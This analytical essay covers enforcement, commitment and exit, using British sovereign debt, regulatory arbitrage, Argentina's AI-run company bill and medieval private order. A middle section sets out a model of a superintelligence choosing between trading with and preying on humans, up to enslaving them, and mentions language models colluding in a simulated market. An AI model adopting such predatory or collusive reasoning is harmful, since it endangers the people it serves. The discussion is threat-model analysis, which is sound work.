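De facto power can also hurt the party that has it. A king who can refuse to repay a loan will struggle to borrow, even if he intends to repay. Economists call this the *commitment problem*. Others have little reason to rely on a promise that its maker can later break without penalty. If lenders want an average return of 5% and think the king will repay with probability 0.8, they must charge 31%. The high rate gives him a further reason to default.

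In 1617, James I of England borrowed about £100,000 for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown later cut the rate to 8% and didn't repay the principal until 1628. North and Weingast (1989) explain in *Constitutions and Commitment* why a king's concern for his reputation didn't prevent this. Reputation matters to a ruler who expects to borrow again, but a king who might lose his throne in a war cares much more about having money now.

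They argue that the settlement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William III and Mary II replaced James II, made the Crown's promises believable. The king could no longer raise taxes, change the terms of loans or dismiss judges on his own. Parliament, which represented the wealthy, including the government's lenders, could now block a default. The arrangement lasted because both sides gained from keeping it. Parliament gave William enough tax revenue to fight France, and the Crown knew that its opponents had already removed two kings. Parliament couldn't easily abuse its new position because it needed the cooperation of the Crown and the courts.

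Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 6–8% by the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, dispute what the interest rates show. They find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain's rates were also at least as high as those of European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run.

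Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates are incomplete evidence, because lenders who distrust a king mostly lend him less or refuse him long loans, and loans that were never made have no rates to observe. Cox finds that short-term rates fell from 10% in the early 1690s to between 7% and 9%, and long-term rates fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% by 1699. The amounts changed far more, with England's long-term funded debt rising from nothing before 1693 to £29.6 million by 1715. The growth in lending is the more persuasive evidence, although William's war also made the government want to borrow far more. The war can't explain all of the growth, because Parliament still authorised loans worth 46% of the Crown's annual income in 1699–1700, after the fighting had stopped, compared with about 5% under James II.

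Cox also has a different explanation for Parliament's success. James II received most of his revenue for life, so the money that Parliament could threaten to end was worth only about 7% of his annual income. Parliament first granted William the customs duties for just six months, and the equivalent figure for him and Mary was about 69%. In this account, the threat to dethrone a king mattered much less, because Parliament had cheaper threats to try first. A designer can copy this more easily than a revolution. If the bidding firm's licence expires every year, the firm has to ask for something regularly, and the operator needs only to say no. A permanent licence leaves the operator to start a fight. (The threat still has to pass the credibility test, so the operator must be able to manage without the firm or with less of it.)

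### Constitutions that citizens defend together

Parliament's powers were also written rules, and somebody had to act if a king ignored them. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a ruler can take 6 from either of two groups, each group loses 1 if it resists, and resistance succeeds only if both join in. When the ruler robs the first group, the second has lost nothing and would lose 1 by resisting. The ruler can therefore rob one group with the other's consent, and perhaps rob the other the next year with the first's consent.

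The groups can protect themselves if each expects to get help later only by giving help now. But they also have to agree on what counts as a breach, or one will resist while the other sees nothing wrong. A constitution can create that agreement by setting limits that both recognise. Mailath and colleagues similarly argue that laws work by changing what people expect of each other. The limits are then *self-enforcing*, because a ruler who expects joint resistance does better by staying within them.

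James II's reign fits this account well. He inherited a campaign to rewrite the charters of towns that elected members of Parliament. The campaign nearly eliminated the opposition Whigs, who won only one of the 104 seats that the rechartered towns filled in the mid-1680s. James then turned on his own supporters, who joined the Whigs to remove him. The settlement afterwards made such resistance easier to organise. As Cox points out, it banned a standing army without Parliament's consent, so a king who planned to crush Parliament would have to break the law early, while his opponents still had time to respond.

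### When the governed party is stronger than the enforcer

In all these cases, the weaker side could overpower the stronger one by acting together. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would happen if it couldn't. A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans. Thompson assumes that the superintelligence wants resources, gives human welfare no weight, and can either buy zinc from people or steal it.

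In the first version, humans can still punish the AI. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. If it steals, humans compare the cost of a sanction, C, with the harm from letting the theft pass, H. They impose the sanction only if C is less than H. The AI can work this out in advance, so it trades only in that case. The same backward induction showed that the threat to suspend the power company was empty.

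Thompson then removes the sanction and considers three other restraints.

With *rival AI systems*, people who lose everything to one AI can move part of their production to another's territory. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything once, T what it gains each period by taking a moderate share, and s what it gains each period after people have left. Its discount factor δ is the present value of one unit received next period. The AI takes only the moderate share if

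δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 60 and s = 20, δ must be at least 0.5.

The same inequality applies to a single dominant AI, for a different reason. Nobody can leave, but people who have lost everything have little reason to produce, so the AI's later takings fall to s. A patient AI would therefore tax people, as a rational autocrat would, rather than take everything. Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's term *encompassing interest* for a ruler's stake in its subjects' output.

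Finally, the AI may have only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The goods are worth E to the AI on delivery, and its alternative, leaving people alone and spending its effort elsewhere, is worth I. The AI pays as long as βE ≥ I, where β is its discount factor between payment and delivery. With E = 50 and I = 30, β must be at least 0.6. People deliver the goods because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

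Thompson concludes that full predation, the worst outcome, occurs only if humans have no credible sanction and no exit, and the AI is short-sighted. Training AI systems to care only about the near future, as some safety researchers have proposed, could therefore make a powerful one more predatory. Thompson acknowledges that even without full predation, an AI with an encompassing interest might enslave people and look after them only as far as doing so raised their output.

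### Three ways the argument can fail

**Human output may stop being worth taking.** The result depends on the assumption that S > T > s. Suppose the AI can run the mines itself with better machines, so that after seizing everything it earns s = 70 a period. The inequality then requires δ to be at least 40/30, which is impossible because δ is less than 1. The AI now gains more by seizing everything, however patient it is, and a patient AI has more reason to invest in replacing people.

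Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better at everything, it may gain by leaving mining to humans and using its own computing power for harder work. But comparative advantage shows only that some trade is worthwhile, not that people will earn enough to live on. People also occupy land and use energy that the AI might want. Thompson separately considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people as a side effect, and suggests that they could pay it to do less harm. That would work only if people owned something the AI wanted and couldn't take.

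**Rivals may collude.** Thompson treats collusion as a kind of monopoly, so people can no longer switch to a rival, but the AIs still have an encompassing interest. They have that interest if they agree on how much each may take and can enforce the agreement. If they only stop competing for people and all draw on the same population, each has reason to take more before the others do. Advance payment doesn't work well then either, because another AI could seize the zinc before delivery. The language models in the Cournot market colluded severely in half of the runs without rules, so a designer shouldn't count on rivalry among AI systems to last.

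**Seizing everything at once may be the AI's best option.** If taking everything today is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the AI must have a discount factor of at least 0.96 to hold back. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has a short future, much like a king who fears losing a war, however long its files could last. Rivalry can also shorten the AI's horizon, since a system that might lose its territory next year has less reason to preserve what people produce there. Competition helps people in one version of the model, but it can also weaken the patience that protects them in another.

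The model is still useful because it shows that strength and indifference to human welfare don't by themselves lead to predation. But its third condition should probably be broader than short-sightedness, because patience protects people only while they are worth more to the AI as producers than their property would be without them.

Thompson suggests that a dominant AI might commit to a fixed tax rate so that people produce more. But by assumption nobody could hold it to that rate, so people would have about as little reason to trust its promise as they had to trust James I's.

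### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about governments, without assuming superintelligence or a seizure of power. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes, soldiers and officials. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If AI systems do most of the work, the state can collect its revenue from their owners and staff its offices and security forces with machines. Strikes and tax revolts then become less effective, and elections may continue even though the state no longer has a material reason to respect them.

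Medieval rulers behaved in a similar way. North and Weingast report that these rulers mostly honoured their debts, but that several major defaults came when a second, usually larger source of money appeared. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants could lend to him on a larger scale.

Oil states provide a modern test, with mixed results. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil didn't generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen argued in response in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil income that foreign companies had been keeping. Norway stayed democratic, but its democracy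 was firmly established before it found oil. Its government also still needs Norwegians to work, police and fight, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost nobody.

Another reply is that people would still have votes and could own shares in the companies that earn the money, but these are de jure powers. Governments in most democracies treat pensioners well even though they do little paid work, but pensioners can rely on a working population that expects to grow old. A stronger reply is that AI could also help citizens with the problem Weingast identified, of noticing breaches and organising against them. It is hard to say whether this would outweigh better surveillance. Automating the army seems to make an important difference, because many of James II's officers deserted him in 1688, whereas an automated army won't desert unless somebody has built it to refuse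 illegal orders.

The argument is therefore convincing about which way incentives would move, but much less convincing about how fast. Louisiana still had about 130,000 registered Black voters 19 years after the troops left. Habit and expectation can sustain rights for some time. A society could use that time to give citizens new kinds of power, or it could wrongly conclude from the delay that their rights are safe.

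### Signs that a rule has outlived the power behind it

- The text is the same but the results have changed. Louisiana's voter rolls revealed what the Fifteenth Amendment did not. For the bidding ban, the equivalent is the amount in fines that the operator has actually collected from its largest firms.
- An outside backer has left or lost interest, like the federal troops in 1877. The operator should know which court, ministry or police force would act if a firm refused to pay, and when it last did so.
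- The stronger party has found a substitute for whatever the weaker party supplies. If the firm used to need the operator's market to sell its electricity and now sells most of it through private contracts, the threat of suspension has shrunk even though the rulebook still contains it.
- Permissions that used to expire have become permanent, or officials renew them without looking.
- The losers from a reform spend more on lobbying than they did before it, and decisions come out much as they used to.
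- People who would have to resist a breach together can't say what would count as one. If half the market's members think that late payment of a fine is normal, a firm can stop paying by degrees.

An operator can test its actual power before a crisis by fining its largest firm for a small, clear breach and checking whether the firm pays on time. If the firm ignores a $50,000 fine and nobody makes it pay, the operator should assume that it couldn't collect a $50 million one.

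## Checking whether participants can leave

An operator that can collect a $50 million fine from its largest firm may still lose the firm to another market. Suppose a neighbouring exchange allows the banned bidding practice, and moving there costs the firm $3 million a year in higher fees and worse prices. The firm regains the $10 million a year it made from the practice, so it ends up $7 million a year better off than if it had stayed and obeyed.

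A participant will bear a burden only up to its cost of leaving. Call that yearly cost L. A firm that stays can obey, which costs it the gain g, or break the rule and expect to pay pf in fines. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so it stays only if

min(g, pf) ≤ L

A ban deters the firm only if pf ≥ g, so it can deter the firm without driving it away only if L ≥ g. Here L is $3 million and g is $10 million, so no fine can do this. The present ban's expected fine of $5 million is too small to deter the breach but large enough to drive the firm away.

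The firm may not have to move, because the operator may withdraw the ban if it believes the firm's threat to leave. So the firm has an incentive to exaggerate how easily it could leave. How similar firms responded to earlier rule changes is better evidence than what this firm says in a consultation.

Regulatory arbitrage also includes relabelling, which can cost little more than legal fees. Before the 2008 crisis, banks moved loans and securities into separate vehicles called conduits and guaranteed the conduits' debts. They worded the guarantees as short-term credit lines, for which the rules required little or no capital. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) found in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* that the risk had stayed with the banks, which bore most of the losses when the market collapsed, while the conduits' investors bore very little.

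### When competition between jurisdictions helps

Exit can also improve rules. Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) makes the classic case. Paul Samuelson had argued that people hide how much they value public services to avoid paying for them. Tiebout replied that households reveal their preferences for local services when they choose where to live. A family may pick a town with high taxes and good schools, while a retired couple picks one with lower taxes and worse schools. If there are enough towns, people get roughly the services they are willing to pay for, and a wasteful town loses residents.

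Tiebout explicitly assumed that people can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job, and that no town's policies affect its neighbours. The last assumption matters most for enforcement, because a town that lets a tannery poison a river collects the tannery's taxes while the towns downstream get the pollution.

The people a rule protects must also be able to leave roughly as easily as the people it restrains. In the electricity market, the firm can leave at a cost of $3 million a year, but its customers can't connect their houses to another grid. Competition between exchanges would therefore favour the firm.

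### Delaware company law

American companies can incorporate in any state, wherever they do business, and courts in other states generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between managers and shareholders. About two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies have chosen Delaware, which gets around a quarter of its revenue from company taxes and fees.

William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that competition between states for incorporation fees produced a race for the bottom. Managers choose where a company incorporates, so a state that wants the fees will write laws that suit managers at shareholders' expense. Cary wanted federal minimum standards. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company if the law protected them badly. Its managers would then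 find it harder to raise money, and a buyer could take over the company cheaply and replace them. Winter therefore argued that competition pushes the law towards what shareholders want.

Roberta Romano's *Law as a Product* (1985) supported Winter's side with evidence that share prices tended to rise around the time companies announced a move to a new state. But companies often move as part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, and investors may have been reacting to the plan. Romano also argued that Delaware is a reliable partner because it depends on the fees and so has much to lose by making its law worse.

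Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more, relative to their assets, than similar companies elsewhere. But Guhan Subramanian reported in 2004 that this advantage existed only among small companies and disappeared after 1996. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2003 that states with stronger laws against takeovers were better at keeping local companies. This is a problem for Winter's argument, which relies on takeovers to discipline managers.

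The evidence counts against Cary's claim that Delaware does shareholders serious harm, but it doesn't establish that competition produces the best law for them. It also provides almost no information about workers, customers or accident victims, who don't set the share price.

Delaware does respond to the threat of exit. In January 2024, one of its judges cancelled a pay package for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion, and Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that June. Other companies considered leaving, and in March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with a controlling owner. (The state's Supreme Court restored Musk's package in December 2025.)

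### Ships that choose their own law

At sea, the people harmed have no say in which country's law applies. A ship on the high seas is mainly subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and many countries will register a ship that has no other connection with them. American owners began registering their ships in Panama in the 1920s, some of them to serve alcohol during Prohibition. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage.

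Shipowners who register their ships abroad save on tax and can hire crews from wherever wages are low. In 2011, the US Maritime Administration estimated that a ship under the American flag cost about 2.7 times as much to run as one under a foreign flag, and that its crew cost more than five times as much. The country of registration is supposed to inspect its ships and discipline their owners. But a register that depends on fees will lose customers if it is much stricter than its rivals.

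Shipowners often put each ship in a separate company, which makes the owners hard to sue. The tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002 and covered hundreds of miles of coast in oil. It flew the flag of the Bahamas, belonged to a Liberian company and had Greek managers. Spanish courts put the damage at more than €1.5 billion, and Spain spent two decades pursuing the ship's insurer.

European governments had already found a partial solution. After the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its cargo on the coast of Brittany in 1978, 14 countries agreed in the Paris Memorandum of 1982 to each inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at their ports. Since 2011, members have chosen ships by risk, inspecting high-risk ships every five or six months and low-risk ships every two or three years. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, and members ban repeatedly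 detained ships from every port in the region. Inspectors apply the same international standards to every ship, even if the country where it is registered never signed the treaties that set them.

An owner can change a ship's flag within days, but the cargo still has to go to Rotterdam. Once European ports enforced the rules, escaping them meant giving up the European market rather than just paying a registration fee. The ports had to act together because a single strict port would have lost traffic to its neighbours. Inspectors now make roughly 17,000 visits a year and detain about 4% of ships. Using Swedish records, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) found 63% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. Part of that drop may have occurred because some ships were at their worst when first inspected.

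### Tankers that avoid the inspectors

Port inspectors can't enforce rules on a ship that never enters their ports. In December 2022, the European Union banned most seaborne imports of Russian oil, and the G7 countries forbade their insurers and shipping companies to handle Russian oil sold above a set price. Traders responded by building a *shadow fleet* of mostly old tankers with hidden owners and doubtful insurance. These tankers load in Russian ports and unload in countries such as India and China, and many pass through Danish waters without calling at a European port. The Paris Memorandum on port inspection suspended Russia in 2022, so its other members can't rely on Russian inspections at the loading port either.

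By the end of 2025, the EU had barred nearly 600 ships from its ports and from European services. Under pressure, many ship registers expelled listed tankers, and some of these then sailed under flags they had no right to fly. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank, counted 113 falsely flagged ships in the Russian trade in the first nine months of 2025. They carried about 11 million tonnes of oil, worth €4.7 billion.

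A ship flying a false flag has no nationality, so any country's warships may legally board it. The French navy boarded the tanker *Boracay* in September 2025, and American forces seized the *Skipper* off Venezuela that December. Some tankers have since moved to Russia's register. Their papers are now genuine, and a navy that wants to stop them has to consider how Russia will react. The inspection system works on owners who need European ports or fear losing their ships, and a government that protects those ships can remove both pressures.

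### A minimum tax with an exemption

Profits are easier to move than ships, since a company can sell its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay the subsidiary to use them. In October 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% in every country where they earn profits. If a group's tax rate in a country is t, it owes a top-up tax of

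(15% − t) × (profit − allowance)

where the allowance depends on the group's staff and equipment there. A group that earns $100 million in a country, pays 5% and has an allowance of $20 million owes another $8 million.

The agreement can work without every country joining. The low-tax country can collect the $8 million. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country also declines, other countries where the group operates can collect it. A tax haven that stays out therefore loses the revenue to another country without saving the group any money. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15% tax on large multinationals in 2025.

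The United States never adopted these rules. In 2025, Congress considered an extra tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, but dropped it when the other G7 governments agreed to an exemption. The wider group of countries accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026. Groups with an American parent still pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders, but they are now exempt from other countries' parent-company rule and from the final backstop.

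American multinationals do face a US minimum tax on foreign profits, at a rate of roughly 12.6% to 14%. But the tax is based on their worldwide average, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes in a haven. A haven without its own top-up tax can therefore compete for American profits again. The agreement raised the cost of leaving for most multinationals, but the United States had enough de facto power to obtain an exemption for its own.

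### Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

Argentina hopes to attract AI businesses much as Liberia attracted ships. In 2026, President Javier Milei's government proposed a new company law that would recognise companies run by AI agents. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that officials are also offering low corporate tax and promising not to regulate AI itself.

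The government's draft of 28 May, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), defines an *automated company* as one that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for ordinary operations. Such a company must declare this in its articles and include "Automatizada" in its name.

If the AI causes harm, the company pays from its own assets. Its owners lose only what they agreed to contribute, and the article that creates the category doesn't require the company to hold a minimum sum or buy insurance. A court could pursue the owners or controllers only in exceptional cases where they used the company to break the law. The draft also keeps managers, who may be people or other companies, but a company acting as manager must appoint a person to do the work. Managers must configure and supervise any AI they use. They pay only for harm they cause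 deliberately or through fault, so if a well-supervised agent does the damage, victims can collect little from a company with few assets.

The draft also creates a company form for the *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), which runs on rules written into software, often on a blockchain. A DAO needs a human representative, who is liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers and breaches of the law or of instructions. The person who sets up the DAO has unlimited liability only for the setup debts, which pass to the DAO when it is registered.

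The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that AI systems, unlike human executives, can't go to prison, so an AI might take risks or exploit loopholes that would frighten a person, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. He also called legal personality an all-purpose key to the financial, economic and political systems, as quoted by La Nación (2026).

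Milei replied in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that if AI-run firms are riskier, victims need a company with identifiable assets to claim against even more. These firms would face the same penalties as any other company. Harari had also argued that an AI would treat bankruptcy as death and do anything to avoid it, and Milei concluded that such an AI would probably be more cautious than a human executive.

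The point about assets holds only if the company has some, and the draft leaves that largely to the company's owners. The comparison between bankruptcy and death is weaker, because bankruptcy deters an agent only if the agent is trying to keep the company in business, which a designer would have to test. The same software could also be running another company the next day. But Harari's objection applies more to Milei's description of the plan than to the draft, under which human managers can still be prosecuted and sued. Owners can already use AI agents inside an ordinary limited company, so the bill may change less than either Harari or Milei suggests.

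At a Senate hearing on 11 August, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen said the reform would serve only to limit business owners' liability. According to Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*, Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, supported it, saying Argentine founders were leaving for places with laws like Delaware's. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, then announced a change requiring every automated company to have a human or a legal person responsible for it. Since a legal person can be another company, the change will help victims only if that company has money or insurance.

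*El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026) reported that the government was still negotiating for votes at the end of August. The bill had not passed by 2 October, when *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) still described it as a proposal.

If the Argentine proposal passes, other countries will have to decide how to treat Argentine companies that trade with them. The bidding firm could place its trading agent in an automated company with $1 million in assets, which would cut its expected fine from $5 million to $100,000. The operator can respond as the European ports did, by ignoring where a member is registered and admitting only members that post a bond or have a solvent guarantor.

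### Models that anyone can download

An AI model is a set of files, consisting mainly of a long list of numbers called *weights*. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a fast commercial connection can send abroad in about 15 minutes. An agent's owner can therefore move the agent to a country with weaker rules for little more than the price of renting computers there. The owner's customers, bank and staff are harder to move, and the agent still needs computing and payment services wherever it runs.

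A developer can also refuse to enter a market. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because the rules there were too unpredictable. Staying out costs the developer European revenue, so the threat is more believable from a company that gives its models away than from one that sells access.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, regulators can't control the model by keeping any single participant in or shutting it out. Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, after DeepSeek said that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model that month, so Italians could still download the model or use copies that American companies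 hosted. The order covered DeepSeek's service, which was the regulator's main concern, but would have done little about a danger in the model itself.

A regulator can test a model and impose conditions before its weights are released, while there is still a developer to hold responsible. A later order to withdraw the model stops new official downloads but doesn't delete existing copies. After release, rules have to apply to whoever hosts or uses the model. Such rules may work well for a bank or hospital but badly for an anonymous user with a few rented machines.

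### Raising the cost of leaving

**Market access.** The operator's government could bar anyone who uses the banned practice on any exchange from selling electricity in the region. Leaving would then cost the firm its customers, worth perhaps $200 million a year, instead of $3 million. The EU's AI Act similarly covers developers outside Europe that sell models there. Such a rule fails against participants who don't need the market, such as the shadow fleet. It also fails if the enforcer can't detect the practice from inside its own borders, or needs the participant too much to exclude it, as the region needs the firm's power plants.

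**Agreements between states.** If the neighbouring exchange adopts the same ban, the firm gains nothing by moving there. But if the neighbour earns $1 million a year in fees from the firm and none of its own customers are harmed, it has no reason to agree unless somebody pays it. A third exchange could then make the same demand. The minimum tax avoids this problem because its members can all tax some part of the same corporate group, so they can collect what an outsider doesn't. This wouldn't work for AI safety checks, because no member can make up for the checks that a foreign developer skipped. Agreements also tend to fail when a powerful state wants an exemption, or when one state that stays out is big enough to take everybody who leaves.

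**Liability that follows the owner.** A government can hold the people or parent company behind an activity responsible wherever it takes place. The United States taxes its citizens even if they live abroad, and taxes many wealthy ones on unrealised gains when they give up their citizenship. If the bidding firm's parent has its headquarters and $2 billion of assets in the operator's country, a law could fine the parent for the practice on any exchange, so moving the trades wouldn't avoid the fine. The parent would have to move too, which is slower and more expensive. This remedy fails when the owner is hidden, has few assets or lives under a government that won't cooperate. It also does little about a downloaded model, since the developer no longer controls the copy and the person running it may be impossible to find.

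Making the parent company liable looks like the best first choice for enforcing the bidding ban, because it needs neither the neighbour's consent nor a threat to cut off the region's electricity. The operator should get this liability into law before announcing stricter inspections, while the parent still has assets in the country.

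## Enforcing rules without a state

Holding a parent company liable works only if some court can reach the parent. Medieval merchants who traded across the Mediterranean often had no court that could reach the other trader, and people who trade online under invented names often have none either. Traders in this position can still enforce rules by refusing to deal with anyone who breaks them. This is *private order*, in which participants enforce the rules themselves through reputation, exclusion or repeated dealing.

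### What a cheat stands to lose

Suppose traders take over from the market operator and stop dealing with anyone who defrauds one of them. A single fraud gains a trader g = $10 million, and honest trade earns v = $4 million a year. Let d be the weight that the trader puts on next year, so that a dollar next year is worth d dollars today. A cheat loses v in every later year, which is worth

dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d)

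today. Fraud doesn't pay as long as

g ≤ dv/(1 − d)

The cheat loses $36 million if d is 0.9, which is more than enough to deter the fraud, but only $9.3 million if d is 0.7, which leaves the fraud profitable.

The weight d depends on both patience and the chance that the market stays open. If the interest rate is 5% and there is a 5% chance each year that the market closes, d is about 0.9. If the chance of closure rises above 25%, d falls below 0.71 and the threat of exclusion no longer deters the fraud. A group that has kept its members honest for decades can therefore quickly stop deterring fraud once members expect the group to break up.

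The other traders also have to find out about a fraud. If only one fraud in ten becomes known, the expected loss is $3.6 million even when d is 0.9. At least 28% of frauds must become known before exclusion deters them. But exclusion takes away future profits rather than existing assets, so it can deter a judgment-proof trader whom no fine would deter.

### Starting again under a new name

If a cheat can buy a new identity for $1 million and carry on trading, the fraud costs $1 million instead of $36 million or $9.3 million, so it pays at either value of d.

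*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models how much a group loses when its members can change names freely. In the model, people meet at random and choose whether to cooperate, and in each period a share α of them leaves and is replaced by newcomers. If names are permanent, nearly everyone cooperates. If members can change names freely, the group could still threaten to stop cooperating after a single breach, but then one malicious member or one mistyped key would end cooperation for everyone.

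A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers accept bad treatment until they have a record. The average payoff then falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of members who leave each period. If a tenth leave, the loss is around 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes.

For the traders with d at 0.9, three years without profit would be enough. A returning cheat would lose about $9.8 million in present value, plus $1 million for the new name. But every honest newcomer would also go three years without profit, and anyone who planned to trade for only three years would stay out. Real dues are usually milder. On eBay in the 1990s, some sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers at once.

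An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee large enough to deter rich cheats may shut out poor honest traders. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that checks who people are and gives each person one permanent pseudonym per market. With the right encryption, even the intermediary can't tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. (Identity systems for AI agents need to solve the same problem for software that anyone can copy.)

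### Punishment by strangers

Two traders may never meet again, so someone other than the victim has to punish cheating. Michihiro Kandori studied when this is possible in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992).

In the extreme case, traders know nothing about one another and see only what happens in their own deals. As Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain, Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that cooperation can survive even then if anyone who is cheated then cheats every later partner. Dishonesty spreads until it reaches the person who started it. This punishment is slow and destructive. In a group of 1,000 traders who pair up at random once a year, cheating would take about ten years to reach half of them, and one honest mistake could set it off.

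Kandori's second result is more useful to a designer. If a group gives each person a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and updates it systematically, strangers can sustain any arrangement that benefits them all. They need to know only whether a partner is currently in good standing, not the partner's whole history. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* similarly contrasts small groups, where members can see who misbehaved and exclude them, with large groups, where information is scarcer.

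### A judge without police

Somebody has to keep the labels accurate. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) give this job to a judge who has no power to seize property. Their model draws on the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant there could supply worse goods than promised and leave before the buyer noticed.

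In the model, a deal goes through four steps:

1. Each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. They trade honestly only if both have asked and neither has one.
2. They carry out the deal, and either may cheat.
3. A victim who asked beforehand can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge awards damages.
4. The cheat decides whether to pay. The judge records any refusal.

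Nobody forces the cheat to pay, but a trader with an unpaid judgment can't find honest partners again. Victims complain because they expect to receive the damages. Traders pay for the initial check because without it they couldn't complain, so their partners would cheat them.

If the checks cost each of our traders $0.4 million a year, honest trade is worth $3.6 million a year to each of them, or $32.4 million in future profits when d is 0.9. The damages must cost the cheat at least $10 million to make fraud unprofitable, but no more than $32.4 million, or the cheat will leave the market instead of paying. They must also cover the victim's cost of complaining. When d is 0.7, the upper limit drops to $8.4 million, which is below the $10 million minimum, so no award works. The judge lowers the cost of using reputation, but traders must still have enough future profit at stake for the damages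 to be enforceable.

The judge could also threaten to record a false judgment against a trader who doesn't pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders may do best to refuse, because anyone who pays once will face the same demand every time. If they refuse, the judge loses fees and gains nothing. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a trader from bribing the judge to hide a genuine unpaid judgment, and they don't solve that problem.

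The fairs are disputed evidence for the model. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. Even Milgrom and colleagues mention that the fairs jailed merchants caught cheating while still there. The real judges therefore seem to have lacked police only once a merchant had left, whereas the model assumes they had none at all. The model is a good guide to what a register of unpaid debts can do, but the fairs don't show that a register alone would have been enough to enforce contracts.

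### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribis were Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could sell a merchant's goods and lie about the price. Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders controlled their agents through a *coalition*. Members hired one another, shared news about agents and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a fellow member. Refusing served a merchant's own interest, because an agent whom others already shunned had less to lose by cheating again.

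Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, call this account untenable. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. But they accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped with informal enforcement.

Much of the argument concerns individual letters. Fellow traders accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, who lived in Jerusalem, of embezzling another Maghribi's money, and Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using Abūn as their agent. Edwards and Ogilvie objected that the accusation came up in court and that Abūn's reputation was secondary to the legal case. They added that the traders who reproached him were 315 miles away, closer than Sicily.

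In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replied that the word his critics read as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people gathered. In another letter, Abūn complained that nobody in the region would go into business with him.

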